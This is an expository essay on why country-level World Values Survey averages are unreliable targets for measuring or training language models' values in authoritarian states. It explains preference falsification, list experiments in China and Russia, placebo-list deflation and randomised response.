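# Alternatives to national averages as AI value targets for people living under authoritarian rule

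## Why country averages are a poor target under authoritarian rule

Language models answer questions about religion, family, morality and government for users in nearly every country, and researchers want to know whose values those answers resemble. They usually take survey questions that people in some country have already answered, ask a model the same questions, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. The human result is called the *target*, and developers can also train a model towards it. Very often the target is a *national mean*, which is the average answer, or the share of people agreeing, among all respondents surveyed in a country.

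Country averages usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a cross-national study of values that began in 1981 and whose seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. People in Sweden or New Zealand probably tell WVS interviewers roughly what they think, but in China, Iran or Russia, a truthful answer about the government may put the respondent at risk. The average for such a country mixes sincere opinions with answers people gave out of fear, and like any average, it hides minority views. Researchers have proposed several replacements, each with its own errors.

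### How a survey average becomes a score

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), for example, compares four small open models' answers to 143 World Values Survey questions with those of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. Because the questions use different scales, the paper first converts every answer to a number between 0 and 1. It then averages the squared gap between the model's answer and the country's average over all questions. A score of zero would be a perfect match.

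For comparison, he also scores countries against each other. The United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. In its best set-up, the model Mistral came within 0.022 of the American averages, about as close as Western countries are to one another.

The comparison uses answers from 1,499 Iranian and 3,036 Chinese respondents, taken at face value. Libovický acknowledges that all surveys assume a link between what respondents say and what they do, but he does not examine that assumption. It is a big assumption for Iran, where anonymous online surveys give a very different picture from the WVS.

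Other studies include more authoritarian states. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Anthropic's model Claude with average World Values Survey results from 90 countries on 55 items. Claude's answers correlated at 0.86 with Germany's, but only at 0.34 with Myanmar's and 0.28 with Libya's. Ten of the items concern political authority, including military rule and the fairness of elections. Pourdavood favoured items on which country means differ most, which makes sense for placing a model on a cultural map. But some of the difference between countries may come from how safe it is to answer honestly.

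*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four larger models on 101 WVS questions in a set of countries that included China, Russia, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Its target is the share of people choosing each answer, which is more detailed than the mean but comes from the same interviews. Telling a model which country to consider helped most on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed hard. The models may have little information about what people think of their institutions, or the survey answers in some countries may be a bad guide to what people think. The score cannot separate these explanations, and since the sample also includes democracies, the result is weak evidence for the second.

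False survey answers matter more once a model is trained on them. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the WVS answers of the five demographic groups it matched worst, all of them American. The training used fewer than 1,200 pairs, took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and cut the mismatch by 16.8%. Afterward, the groups Bielik matched worst were elderly Chinese, so they would be the obvious next candidates for the same training. If some of their answers are false, the model would learn those too.

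### Why people state opinions they do not hold

The economist Timur Kuran developed the standard account of concealed opinion. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he distinguishes a person's private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot, from her public preference, the one she conveys to others. *Preference falsification* is when people state an opinion they don't hold because they think stating their real one could endanger or otherwise hurt them.

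In Kuran's model a person with private preference x chooses the public preference y that gives the highest value of

V = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that follow from a stated position. N is the utility of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran leaves the benefit of living under a better government out of the formula because one ordinary person's stated view has almost no effect on who rules. So someone who detests the regime weighs the danger of saying so against the discomfort of hiding it, and the danger is often greater.

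R also depends on what other people do. Siding with the government brings more reward when more people publicly side with it, so each false declaration makes the next one more attractive. This process can reverse very fast. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later his monarchy was over. *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's follow-up, makes the same argument about the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

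Kuran's theory concerns open political declarations, whereas a survey interview with a promise of confidentiality is less public than a rally but less private than a secret ballot. How much people falsify their preferences in the WVS is therefore an empirical question. The theory also takes private preferences as given. People can sincerely hold views that they acquired through censorship and state schooling, and a method that uncovers sincere opinion will count those views as sincere rather than recover what people would think under a free press.

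### The arithmetic of a 90% approval rate

A small model shows what falsification does to an average. Take a yes-or-no question on whether the respondent supports the government. Let t be the true share of supporters, f the share of non-supporters who claim to be supporters, and r the support that the survey reports. Supporters all say yes, and so does a fraction f of everyone else:

r = t + f(1 − t).

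Suppose 60% of people truly support the government and three quarters of the rest pretend to. Support reported in a survey is then r = 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.90, or 90%, even though 40% of people oppose the government.

Now go the other way. A researcher sees r = 0.90 and wants t. There is one equation and there are two unknowns, so a whole range of countries fits the same survey result:

| True support (t) | Share of non-supporters who claim support (f) | Reported support (r) |
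|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.90 |

The top row describes a popular government and the bottom row a hated one. A bigger sample does not help tell them apart. The Chinese sample had 3,036 respondents, which gives a 90% result a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, if we treat the sample as a simple random one. The researcher therefore knows r very precisely, but still knows only that t is no higher than about 0.90.

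Outside information about f would let us determine true support, but it has to be accurate. The formula can be rearranged as 1 − t = (1 − r)/(1 − f), so true dissent equals stated dissent divided by the share of dissenters who speak up. When few of them do, a small error in f produces a large error in t. From the third row to the fourth, f rises by five points and true support drops by ten. Researchers have tried to measure the extent of falsification in China and Russia, mostly with list experiments, which ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

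Trends in reported support are ambiguous too. If true support stays at 60% but people become less afraid, so that f falls from 0.75 to 0.25, reported support drops from 90% to 70% even though nobody has changed their mind.

This model of falsification is crude because it assumes that everyone answers and that people falsify in only one direction, though some government supporters in an opposition stronghold may keep quiet. It still shows how falsification affects a language model's score. If a language model matched private opinion exactly and gave 0.60 where the survey average is 0.90, the squared gap would be 0.09, larger than the average distance between Germany and Iran. Twenty such questions among Libovický's 143 would add about 0.013 to its overall score, more than the distance between the United States and the United Kingdom. A language model that repeated the official line would score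 zero, the best possible score, on all twenty.

### Which questions the problem affects

Only some WVS answers from authoritarian countries are suspect, namely those to *sensitive items*, questions that respondents have reason to fear answering truthfully. The best evidence for this distinction comes from Africa. In *Autocratic trust bias*, Tannenberg used interviews with more than 140,000 people in 36 countries to compare respondents who believed the government had commissioned the survey with those who thought it was independent. The two groups answered questions about the citizen's relation to the state differently in the more autocratic countries, but not in the more democratic ones. They gave similar answers to harmless, apolitical questions under both kinds of regime. The journal version, *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg 2022), extends the data to more than 228,000 respondents in 37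 countries.

These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who suspect the government of running a survey may differ in other ways from those who don't. The harmless questions are a partial check, because a general difference between the groups should have shown up there too.

Whether a survey question is sensitive depends on both the question and the country. Asking about belief in God is harmless in Sweden but sensitive in Iran, where leaving Islam can lead to prosecution. Asking how important family is in someone's life is safe almost anywhere, and for questions like that the national mean has only the ordinary faults of an average.

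Even on sensitive survey questions, high reported support may be sincere. An Afrobarometer working paper, *Impact of self censorship on political party support* (2022), trained an algorithm on answers that showed no markers of self-censorship and used it to re-estimate the doubtful ones. Ruling parties' lead over the opposition changed by more than ten percentage points in nine countries and hardly at all in some others. Some dominant ruling parties kept a large lead after the correction. It would therefore also be a mistake to subtract a standard amount from every autocrat's approval rating.

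### Reach, consent and sincerity

Insincere answers are one of three ways in which a survey can go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

The first problem is that surveys do not reach everyone. The European Social Survey, which *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used to test language models, aims to cover people aged 15 and over who live in private households. This rule is sensible, but it excludes prisoners, whose opinions are not representative in a country that jails its critics. A household survey also cannot reach people who have fled abroad or residents of regions that the authorities have closed to interviewers.

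Some of the people interviewers reach decline to take part, and those who distrust the state may decline more often. A survey has *selection bias* when the people in its sample think differently from those outside it. Poor reach and uneven consent both cause this bias.

Sincerity matters only after that, once a person has sat down and started to answer.

These errors can add up without being detectable from the total. If half the population supports the government, and 60% of supporters but only 30% of opponents agree to an interview, two thirds of the sample will be supporters. If 70% of the opponents in the sample also claim support, the survey will again report 90%. Correcting perfectly for insincere answers would lower the figure to 67%, which is still 17 points too high.

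Survey researchers usually deal with selection bias by *weighting*, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age or region. If people under 30 make up 30% of adults but only 15% of the sample, each of them counts double, and each older respondent counts for about 0.82. This works only if people in the sample think like people of the same age, region and education outside it. In the example above, if supporters and opponents have the same mix of ages, regions and schooling, weighting leaves the sample at two thirds. Weighting by trust in the government would correct the bias, but no census records how many people trust the government.

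Weighting doesn't make answers more sincere either. If a frightened 25-year-old says yes but means no, doubling the weight of that answer counts a false answer twice. Making the sample more varied doesn't solve the problem, because respondents in a varied sample can be just as afraid as those in a uniform one. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which also uses the WVS, covers a range of genders, ages and social classes to reduce representation bias, and describes the remaining concerns about representativeness as a problem for the whole field.

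### What could replace the national mean

One group of proposals changes how questions are asked. A *direct question* asks respondents to state their opinion openly. List experiments and other indirect methods let respondents answer honestly without anyone being able to trace the answer back to them. These indirect methods target f directly, but they don't change reach or consent, because interviewers still have to reach people and get them to agree to take part.

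Other proposals keep the answers but report the full spread of responses, or separate results for regions and social groups. This addresses the problem of averages hiding minorities, which exists even where everyone tells the truth. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, quote earlier researchers who compared models with national populations and admitted that it is "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinion". A finer summary can show the dissent that respondents stated but cannot recover dissent they never voiced, so if f is 0.75, three quarters of the opponents are still recorded incorrectly.

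The remaining option is to survey different people, either emigrants who have left the regime's reach or anonymous volunteers who answer online from inside the country. Fear should affect both groups less, so f should fall. But this introduces selection bias, because people who emigrate or click on a link to a political survey are unlikely to think like those who do neither. Weighting can correct this bias only as far as its condition holds.

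## List experiments: estimating opinions that people will not state

A list experiment estimates how common an opinion is in a group without requiring anyone to state it. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in her 1984 dissertation, and political scientists now use it more than any other indirect questioning method. It is useful under authoritarian rule because researchers can estimate t, the true share of government supporters, without knowing f, the share of non-supporters who claim to be supporters.

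### How counting hides the answer

Researchers randomly split their sample into two groups. The control group gets a list of three harmless items, and the treatment group gets the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents say how many items on their list they agree with, but not which ones. The treatment group's average minus the control group's average estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

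Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, go through an example from January 2015, when they surveyed about 1,600 Russians. The control group saw the names of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, who led three parties of Russia's tame official opposition, and said how many of these politicians they generally supported. The treatment group saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin. The control group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the treatment group 1.92, so the estimate is

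1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81,

or 81% support for Putin. In answer to the direct question, 86% said they supported him.

The subtraction works because people are assigned to the two lists at random. Suppose a person supports c of the three harmless politicians, and let s be 1 if the person supports Putin and 0 if not. People in the control group answer c, and people in the treatment group answer c + s. The average of c should be about the same in both groups, so subtracting the control group's average answer from the treatment group's leaves roughly the average of s, which is the share of Putin supporters. The interviewer learns little about any individual, because a man who answers "two" may support Putin and Zhirinovsky, or he may support Zyuganov and Mironov but not Putin.

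Given estimates of r and t, the formula r = t + f(1 − t) gives f. Here f = (0.86 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.26, so about a quarter of the people who did not support Putin claimed that they did. This figure is very rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the list estimate runs from 70% to 91%. At 70%, f would be 0.53, and at 91% Putin would have been more popular than the direct answers suggested.

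Frye and colleagues also tried a list of dead leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin) and repeated both lists in March 2015. All four list estimates fell between 79% and 81%, compared with 86% and 88% for the direct question. The researchers concluded that Putin's popularity was largely real.

### When a count gives the respondent away

The method needs two assumptions, which *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calls "no liars" and "no design effects". No liars means that respondents count the sensitive item truthfully. No design effects means that adding the sensitive item does not change how they count the other items. The second assumption would fail if, for example, Zyuganov looked less appealing on a list with Putin than on a list without him.

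People have the strongest reason to lie when the number they give reveals their opinion. A treatment-group respondent who dislikes all four politicians should answer zero, but the interviewer would then know that he doesn't support Putin. If he is frightened, he may say "one", which raises the estimate of Putin's support just as a false direct answer would. This is called a *floor effect*. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top of the scale, where an answer of four reveals that the respondent supports everyone on the list. That is safe if the last name on the list is Putin, but dangerous if it is an opposition leader.

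Researchers can choose the harmless items so that few people have to answer zero or the maximum. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked people in China how many of the following they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Few people trust drug users and few distrust everyone they work with, so hardly anyone should have to give either answer. Nicholson and Huang found no evidence of floor or ceiling effects. The Russian lists do this less well, because Russians dislike most of their politicians and many respondents support none of the harmless names. Frye and colleagues call this a clear concern, although their checks found little sign that it changed the estimates much.

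It also helps if outsiders can't check the harmless items. An official might find out whether someone attends a sports match every week and subtract that item from the person's count. It is harder to find out whether someone considers himself a sports fan.

Even a good list experiment solves only part of the problem. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport when they have somebody in mind, think that person can learn their answer, know which answer that person would prefer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. The list is meant to weaken only the belief that the state can find out. Respondents who don't understand how the list hides their answer, or who think any questionnaire with the president's name on it is a trap, will be as afraid as before.

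### What the lists found in China

In June and November 2020, a team of political scientists surveyed about 2,000 people in China online, with different respondents each time. A market research firm recruited them, using quotas to match the sample to the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Respondents first answered direct questions about the government and then saw the same statements again in lists.

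About 94% of respondents said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list estimates were between 65% and 70%. That puts f at about 0.8, so about four in five people who did not support Xi would have said that they did. The published article gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 percentage points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion, and does not explain the difference.

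In the June survey, 64% of respondents said they would not join a protest against the government. Only 8% of these, or about 5% of the whole sample, gave fear as the reason. In the list version, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. But respondents to the direct question had to choose between being afraid and supporting the government's policies, so someone who was both could have picked the policies without lying.

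The researchers regard their list estimates as upper bounds on support, because people who think the state monitors their internet use may not trust a list either. As evidence, they note that estimated support was lowest, at just over 50%, for a statement that doesn't mention Xi, which says China's system of government is best. Remaining fear could explain this, but people may also think better of Xi than of the system. The direct answers fall in the same order, from 94% for Xi to 86% for the system.

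Other list experiments in China found smaller gaps. The most relevant one for language models is the one Wenfang Tang added to the Chinese World Values Survey (WVS) of 2012–13, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. Nicholson and Huang report that 92% of his respondents said they trusted the central government when asked directly, compared with an estimated 88% by list. Other scholars have described this as no falsification at all. If Tang's estimate is right, the WVS average for trust in the Chinese government needs almost no correction. But his harmless items were easy to verify, his lists suffered from floor and ceiling effects, and interviewers in face-to-face surveys have noticed respondents counting items on their fingers. These problems make a list less anonymous and bring its result closer to the direct one.

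Robinson and Tannenberg found gaps of 16 to 22 points with an online sample in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018). Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 25 points from the later published version. The online respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the Chinese population, so these figures may not hold for the country as a whole.

Nicholson and Huang's own survey reached 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China removed the term limit for its president. The gaps were very different across the survey's three sensitive items.

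| Survey | Sensitive item | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, online, 2018 | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Same survey | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Same survey | Removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| Two online waves, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping | about 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
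| Same waves | Government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% | 25–29 |
| Same waves | System of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

In this table, trust in local government needs a small correction for falsification and opinion on the term limit needs a large one, even though both come from the same survey in the same spring. The table therefore does not support a single estimate of falsification for China.

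Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, which is how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. People high in this trait overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, but they did not do so for trust in local government or support for ending the term limit. Part of the 13.7-point gap may therefore reflect deference or good manners rather than fear. This makes little difference for a target, since the stated opinion is insincere either way, but it matters to anyone who reads the gap as a measure of repression.

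The 2020 surveys look extreme compared with the average in earlier research. Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017 and analysed the 264 that had a direct question for comparison and a predicted direction of bias. In 21 of these, researchers expected people to overstate support for an authoritarian regime, and the average gap between the direct question and the list experiment was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 21. In another 13, they expected people to understate opposition, and the average gap was 8 points. Questions about racial, religious and sexual prejudice showed almost no gap, which surprised Blair and colleagues.

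Individual cases vary widely around the average of 14 points. They estimate that half of all true biases in questions about regime support lie between about 5 and 24 points, and that 95% lie between −14 and +42.

The difference between 14 and 8 is also puzzling. If lists tended to give estimates that were too low for some mechanical reason, the gap would be too wide where people overstate an opinion and too narrow where they understate one. Suppose, for illustration, that the true bias is b in both cases and every list estimate is d points too low. Then b + d = 14 and b − d = 8, so b = 11 and d = 3. The true biases may well differ, so this doesn't estimate d. But a similar effect appeared in Russia, and it was much larger than 3 points.

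### Why support for Fidel Castro fell by 22 points

Frye and colleagues repeated their list experiments in Russia between November 2020 and June 2021. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, and in January 2021 the police arrested him on his return to the country and detained many of the people who protested. The Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, again interviewed about 1,600 people per wave. When asked directly, 63% to 69% of respondents said they supported Putin, but the list experiments put his support at 40% to 54%. The gaps ranged from 9 to 23 percentage points, compared with 5 to 9 in 2015.

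This looks like an increase in fear among Russians. If Frye and colleagues had stopped there, they could have reported that fewer than half of Russians really supported Putin.

But they had also run *placebo lists*, which are list experiments on a harmless item. The first was about Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians can presumably praise or criticize safely. If nobody lies about Castro, the direct question and the list should give the same result, and any shortfall in the list estimate is *artificial deflation*, people's tendency to undercount when a list gets longer. The list estimate for Castro was 9 points below the direct one in 2015 and 22 points below it in 2021. The list estimate was also 22 points lower for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and 12 points lower for Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president for the Communist Party.

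| Name on the list | Date | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% | 23 and 19 |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny | February 2021 | 20% | 21% and 15% | −1 and 5 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |

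Where a row has two list figures, the interviewers used two different sets of harmless names. The result for Navalny is the strangest. Supporting him was dangerous, so the list estimate of his support should have been higher than the direct one, but the two were about the same.

In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, a policy memo written before the full article, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022) consider three ways to read these results. The first is that the lists are roughly right. Putin would then have lost far more support since 2015 than the polls showed. But Russians would also have to be hiding their real opinions of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin while speaking freely about Navalny, which is hard to believe.

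The lists may instead have understated everyone's support by a large amount. Putin would then be about as popular as the polls showed, and Navalny would be much more popular than either method showed, because fear would have lowered his support in direct questions and the lists would have understated it too. Frye and colleagues find this explanation the most plausible, though they say they don't fully understand why the lists understate support.

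Alternatively, the deflation may differ between politicians, perhaps depending on how popular each one is, in which case these lists can't measure anyone's support.

The placebo results give some reason to worry about this last possibility. All three placebo lists from 2021 produced estimates between 60% and 64% of the direct figure, which looks more like a proportional loss than a fixed number of points. A list estimate of 21% for Navalny would mean true support of 43% if lists lower the true figure by 22 points, but 34% if they lower it by about 39%.

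A further test in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, did not settle the matter. Putin's support was 84% when people were asked directly and 63% by list, a gap of 21 points, while Castro's gap was 14. Frye and colleagues also replaced the harmless politicians with harmless statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", to check whether lists of politicians were causing the deflation. Deflation got worse with the statements, with gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. A proportional correction based on Castro's statement list would put Putin's true support at 129%, so proportional correction can't be the general rule either.

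Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's, still the natural correction, leaves almost nothing in 2021 and between −2 and 7 points in 2022. Each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 14 points if the errors are independent. This margin is as large as the average bias in the meta-analysis. The Russian data are therefore consistent both with people being completely honest about Putin and with them lying a typical amount.

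Estimates of change over time are more reliable than estimates for a single year. If the deflation was similar in 2021 and 2022, subtracting one year's list estimate from the other's cancels it out. Putin's list estimate rose by 15 to 17 points over that year, and his support when people were asked directly rose by 15, so the wartime rise in his popularity seems to have been real.

None of this includes people who refused to talk to Levada, and cooperation rates in these surveys were only between 43% and 54%.

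### A stress test for the Chinese gap

The published article on the 2020 Chinese surveys reports no placebo list. Its appendix has headings for floor and ceiling effects, attention checks, careless answering and reweighting, but none for a placebo. We should therefore consider how the results would look if the Chinese lists had deflated support as much as the Russian ones did.

As a stress test, not an estimate, we can subtract 22 points, the shortfall for Castro and Brezhnev in 2021, from the average Chinese gap. The gap falls from 28.5 points to 6.5, or from 25.5 to 3.5 using the article's other figure. True support for Xi would then be between 87% and 92% instead of 65% to 70%. A gap of about 13 points would remain for the statement that China's system of government is best.

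The article describes falsification in China as nearly three times as common as in Russia, but it compares Chinese lists from 2020 with Russian lists from 2015. Russian lists from 2020 and 2021 had raw gaps of up to 23 points, almost as wide as the Chinese ones.

It is unclear whether 22 points is a fair amount to subtract, because the Russian interviews were face to face, the Chinese surveys were online, and online lists seem to behave differently. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Endogenous Popularity*, ran a very large online survey in Russian regions in August 2021. Among respondents who had received no extra information, both the direct question and the list put Putin's support at 56%. An earlier version of that project found signs of artificial inflation, where the longer list makes the estimate too high. In another online survey, of 3,000 Russians, support for the war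 in Ukraine was 71% by direct question and 61% by list, a gap of only 10 points.

Riambau and Ostwald, in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, also found inflation, but only among respondents with little education. They recommend adding a statement that must be false to the control list, such as that the respondent has visited the Moon. Both groups then count four items, which removes any effect of list length alone. The Chinese surveys compared a three-item list with a four-item list.

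The question about protest provides the best defence of the Chinese results. Artificial deflation makes list estimates too low, so it could explain the fall in support for Xi but not the rise in fear of protesting, from 8% when people were asked directly to almost 40% in the list experiment. If deflation affected every list, the true share of frightened people is even higher. Inflation could explain the rise in fear, but if it affected every list, Xi's real support is even lower than his list estimate.

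Careless answering pulls every estimate towards 50%. Someone who picks a number at random from 0 to 3 answers 1.5 on average, and someone who picks from 0 to 4 answers 2, so the difference is 0.5 whatever the sensitive item is. Carelessness alone could lower Xi's support from 94% to about 67% only if about 60% of respondents answered at random, and could raise fear of protesting to 40% only if more than 75% did. The researchers report that their results hardly change when they exclude respondents who seemed inattentive.

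Chinese respondents probably hide a good deal of fear. True support for Xi could be anywhere from about two thirds to about 90%, a range nearly as wide as the gap the list experiments were meant to explain.

### What the anonymity costs

List experiments are also imprecise. In January 2015 the margin of error for Putin's support was about 2 points with the direct question and 10 points with the list, although both used the same 1,600 people. This is because only half of the sample sees the sensitive item, and the harmless items add noise to every answer.

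Blair and colleagues work out how much this costs. With N respondents in two groups of equal size, the variances of the two estimates are

Direct question: p(1 − p)/(N − 1)

List experiment: [t(1 − t) + 4V + 4C]/(N − 1)

Here p is the share who say yes when asked directly, t is the true share, V is the variance of the harmless count, and C is the covariance between the harmless count and the sensitive opinion. In the experiments they collected, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With 2,000 respondents, t = 50% and p = 60%, the standard error is 1.1 points for the direct question and 4.1 points for the list. The list estimate's variance is about 14 times as large, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

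A biased but precise answer can be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. If b is the bias of the direct question, the list does better on average when

b² > variance of the list − variance of the direct question.

A list experiment is worth using when the bias in direct questions exceeds 5.6 points for a survey of 1,000 people, or 3.9 points for 2,000. These thresholds come from *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the original article, which gave 5.5 and 4. For a survey of 1,600 people like Levada's, the same formula gives about 4.4 points. The bias in direct questions about authoritarian leaders is probably larger than 4.4 points in most places, so by this rule list experiments are usually worth using for them.

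But the rule assumes that the list estimate is unbiased. If artificial deflation makes it d points too low, d² must be added to the right-hand side. With 2,000 respondents and the 9 points of deflation in Castro's list in 2015, the direct question would have to be off by almost 10 points before the list did better. With 22 points of deflation, it would have to be off by more than 22. On those figures, asking about Putin directly would have been the better choice in 2021 unless more than a fifth of the population was lying about him.

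Showing that people lie when asked directly takes even more respondents than measuring support does. With 1,000 people, the bias in direct answers has to be about 16 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Blair and colleagues judged that in 98 of the 264 experiments they analysed, the sample was so small that the direct question was probably more accurate. Comparing groups is harder still. With 2,000 respondents, two groups must differ by more than 20 points for a list experiment to detect the difference reliably, which makes the method poorly suited to estimating separate regional or ethnic targets.

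Several designs reduce the noise. In a *double list experiment*, every respondent gets two lists with different harmless items, and the sensitive item is on one of them. This cuts the variance in half. Frye and colleagues were able to use this design in four of their six waves from 2015 to 2021, and the gap for Putin was still 12 points wider in March 2021 than in March 2015. Choosing harmless items whose answers tend to offset each other reduces the variance by 40% to 55%. Researchers can also believe everyone who openly admits to the sensitive opinion and use the list only for the rest, but this probably reduces the variance little in a country where 94% claim to support the leader. The largest reduction, 88%, came from a study that used known vote totals, but authoritarian states rarely publish accurate ones.

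Deflation affects a language model's score more than noise does. Libovický's measure squares the gap between the model's answer and the human one. With 1,600 respondents, a list's random error adds about 0.002 to the squared gap on a question. That is small next to the 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and a researcher can calculate it and subtract it. A deflation of 22 points adds 0.048 even when the model is exactly right, and without a placebo list a researcher would not know to subtract it.

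A list experiment also yields only one percentage for one yes-or-no statement, while many WVS questions have four or ten possible answers. To replace twenty sensitive items, a researcher would have to turn each into a statement and run twenty lists, preferably with placebos. This is feasible for a few questions about leaders, elections and religion, but not for a whole benchmark.

### Private opinion depends on what others seem to think

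A list experiment that worked perfectly would measure what people privately think at the time, which depends partly on what they believe everyone else thinks. Buckley and colleagues tested this in four Russian surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. Before asking about Putin, they told everyone except a control group what share of Russians had supported him in recent polls, roughly two thirds. They described this share to some respondents as a strong and stable majority, and told others that only this many Russians supported him and that his rating was lower than in recent years. Both descriptions were true, since his rating was in the sixties after several years above 80%.

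The flattering description had no clear effect, but the unflattering one lowered support by 6 to 11 points when people were asked directly. By itself, this drop could mean that opponents felt safer speaking up once they knew others agreed with them, which is how Kuran explains the sudden collapse of regimes that had seemed popular.

To find out, Buckley and colleagues added a list experiment to the largest survey, which gave them more than 14,000 usable list answers. If people had merely stopped hiding their opposition, the list estimate should not have changed, because a list already lets them express it. Instead it fell by 12 points, about as much as the direct figure, so some respondents seem to have sincerely changed their minds. Artificial deflation is unlikely to explain the drop, because the comparison is between people who saw the same kinds of lists but had read different descriptions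 of the polls.

These results suggest that people's private preferences change with what others appear to think, whereas Kuran's model assumes that only their public preferences do. A respondent who falsely claims to support the government makes it look more popular, and someone who sees the poll may then come to support it sincerely. A list experiment would correct for the false answer but count the other person's support as genuine.

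## Other indirect questions, implicit tests and refusals to answer

List experiments depend on people counting correctly, and in Russia the counts for harmless names fell up to 22 points short. Researchers can avoid counting by adding random noise to yes-or-no answers, testing whether people rate a policy differently once they know who backs it, timing their reactions to words, or looking at which questions they leave unanswered. Of these methods, only adding random noise yields a percentage that could replace a WVS average.

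### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response* in 1965, almost two decades before the first list experiment. The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on the statement "I support the government", and otherwise on "I do not support the government". The respondent says "yes" if the statement is true of them and "no" if it is false, without revealing which statement came up. Supporters and opponents can therefore both say "yes".

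The researcher knows p, having built the spinner. If π is the true share of supporters (the t of earlier formulas), the share of people who say "yes" is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

The first term counts supporters who got the first statement, and the second counts opponents who got the other statement. Suppose p = 0.7 and 55% of respondents say "yes". Then 0.55 = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π, so π = 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, or 62.5% support.

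Dividing by 0.4 also magnifies chance errors. If the share of "yes" answers is off by one point, the estimate is off by two and a half. With n respondents, the variance is

λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²].

In the example, the variance is 1.55/n, compared with 0.23/n for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so randomised response needs 6.6 times as many respondents for the same precision. With 2,000 respondents, its standard error is 2.8 points, still smaller than the 4.1 points of a typical list experiment.

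Raising p reduces the noise but gives respondents less protection. At p = 0.9, the method needs only 1.6 times as many people as a direct question. But 84% of those who say "no" would be opponents of the government, compared with 58% at p = 0.7 and 37.5% in the whole population. Even 58% may be too high in a country where the police act on suspicion.

Many surveys use a simpler version. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, describes one from Nigeria, where interviewers asked people whether they had known any militants during the conflict of 2007 and 2008. Each respondent rolled a die while the interviewer looked away. Those who rolled a 1 had to say "no", those who rolled a 6 had to say "yes", and everyone else was supposed to tell the truth. About a sixth of respondents said "yes" because of the die, and researchers can subtract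 them from the total number of "yes" answers.

EGAP warns that respondents may not feel anonymous. Someone who thinks the interviewer works for the government has little reason to trust that the interviewer isn't looking at the result, or that an online spinner doesn't record where it stopped. The rules also require some people to give an answer that sounds incriminating. A Nigerian who knew no militants but rolled a 6 had to say that he knew some, and in Warner's version a loyal citizen sometimes has to say "no" to a question about the government.

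Cheating distorts the estimate more here than in a direct question. Suppose half of the opponents in the example say "yes" wherever the pointer lands. The formula then gives an estimate of 95% support, because it divides their false answers by 0.4 as well. If half of the opponents lied when asked directly, reported support would be only 81%.

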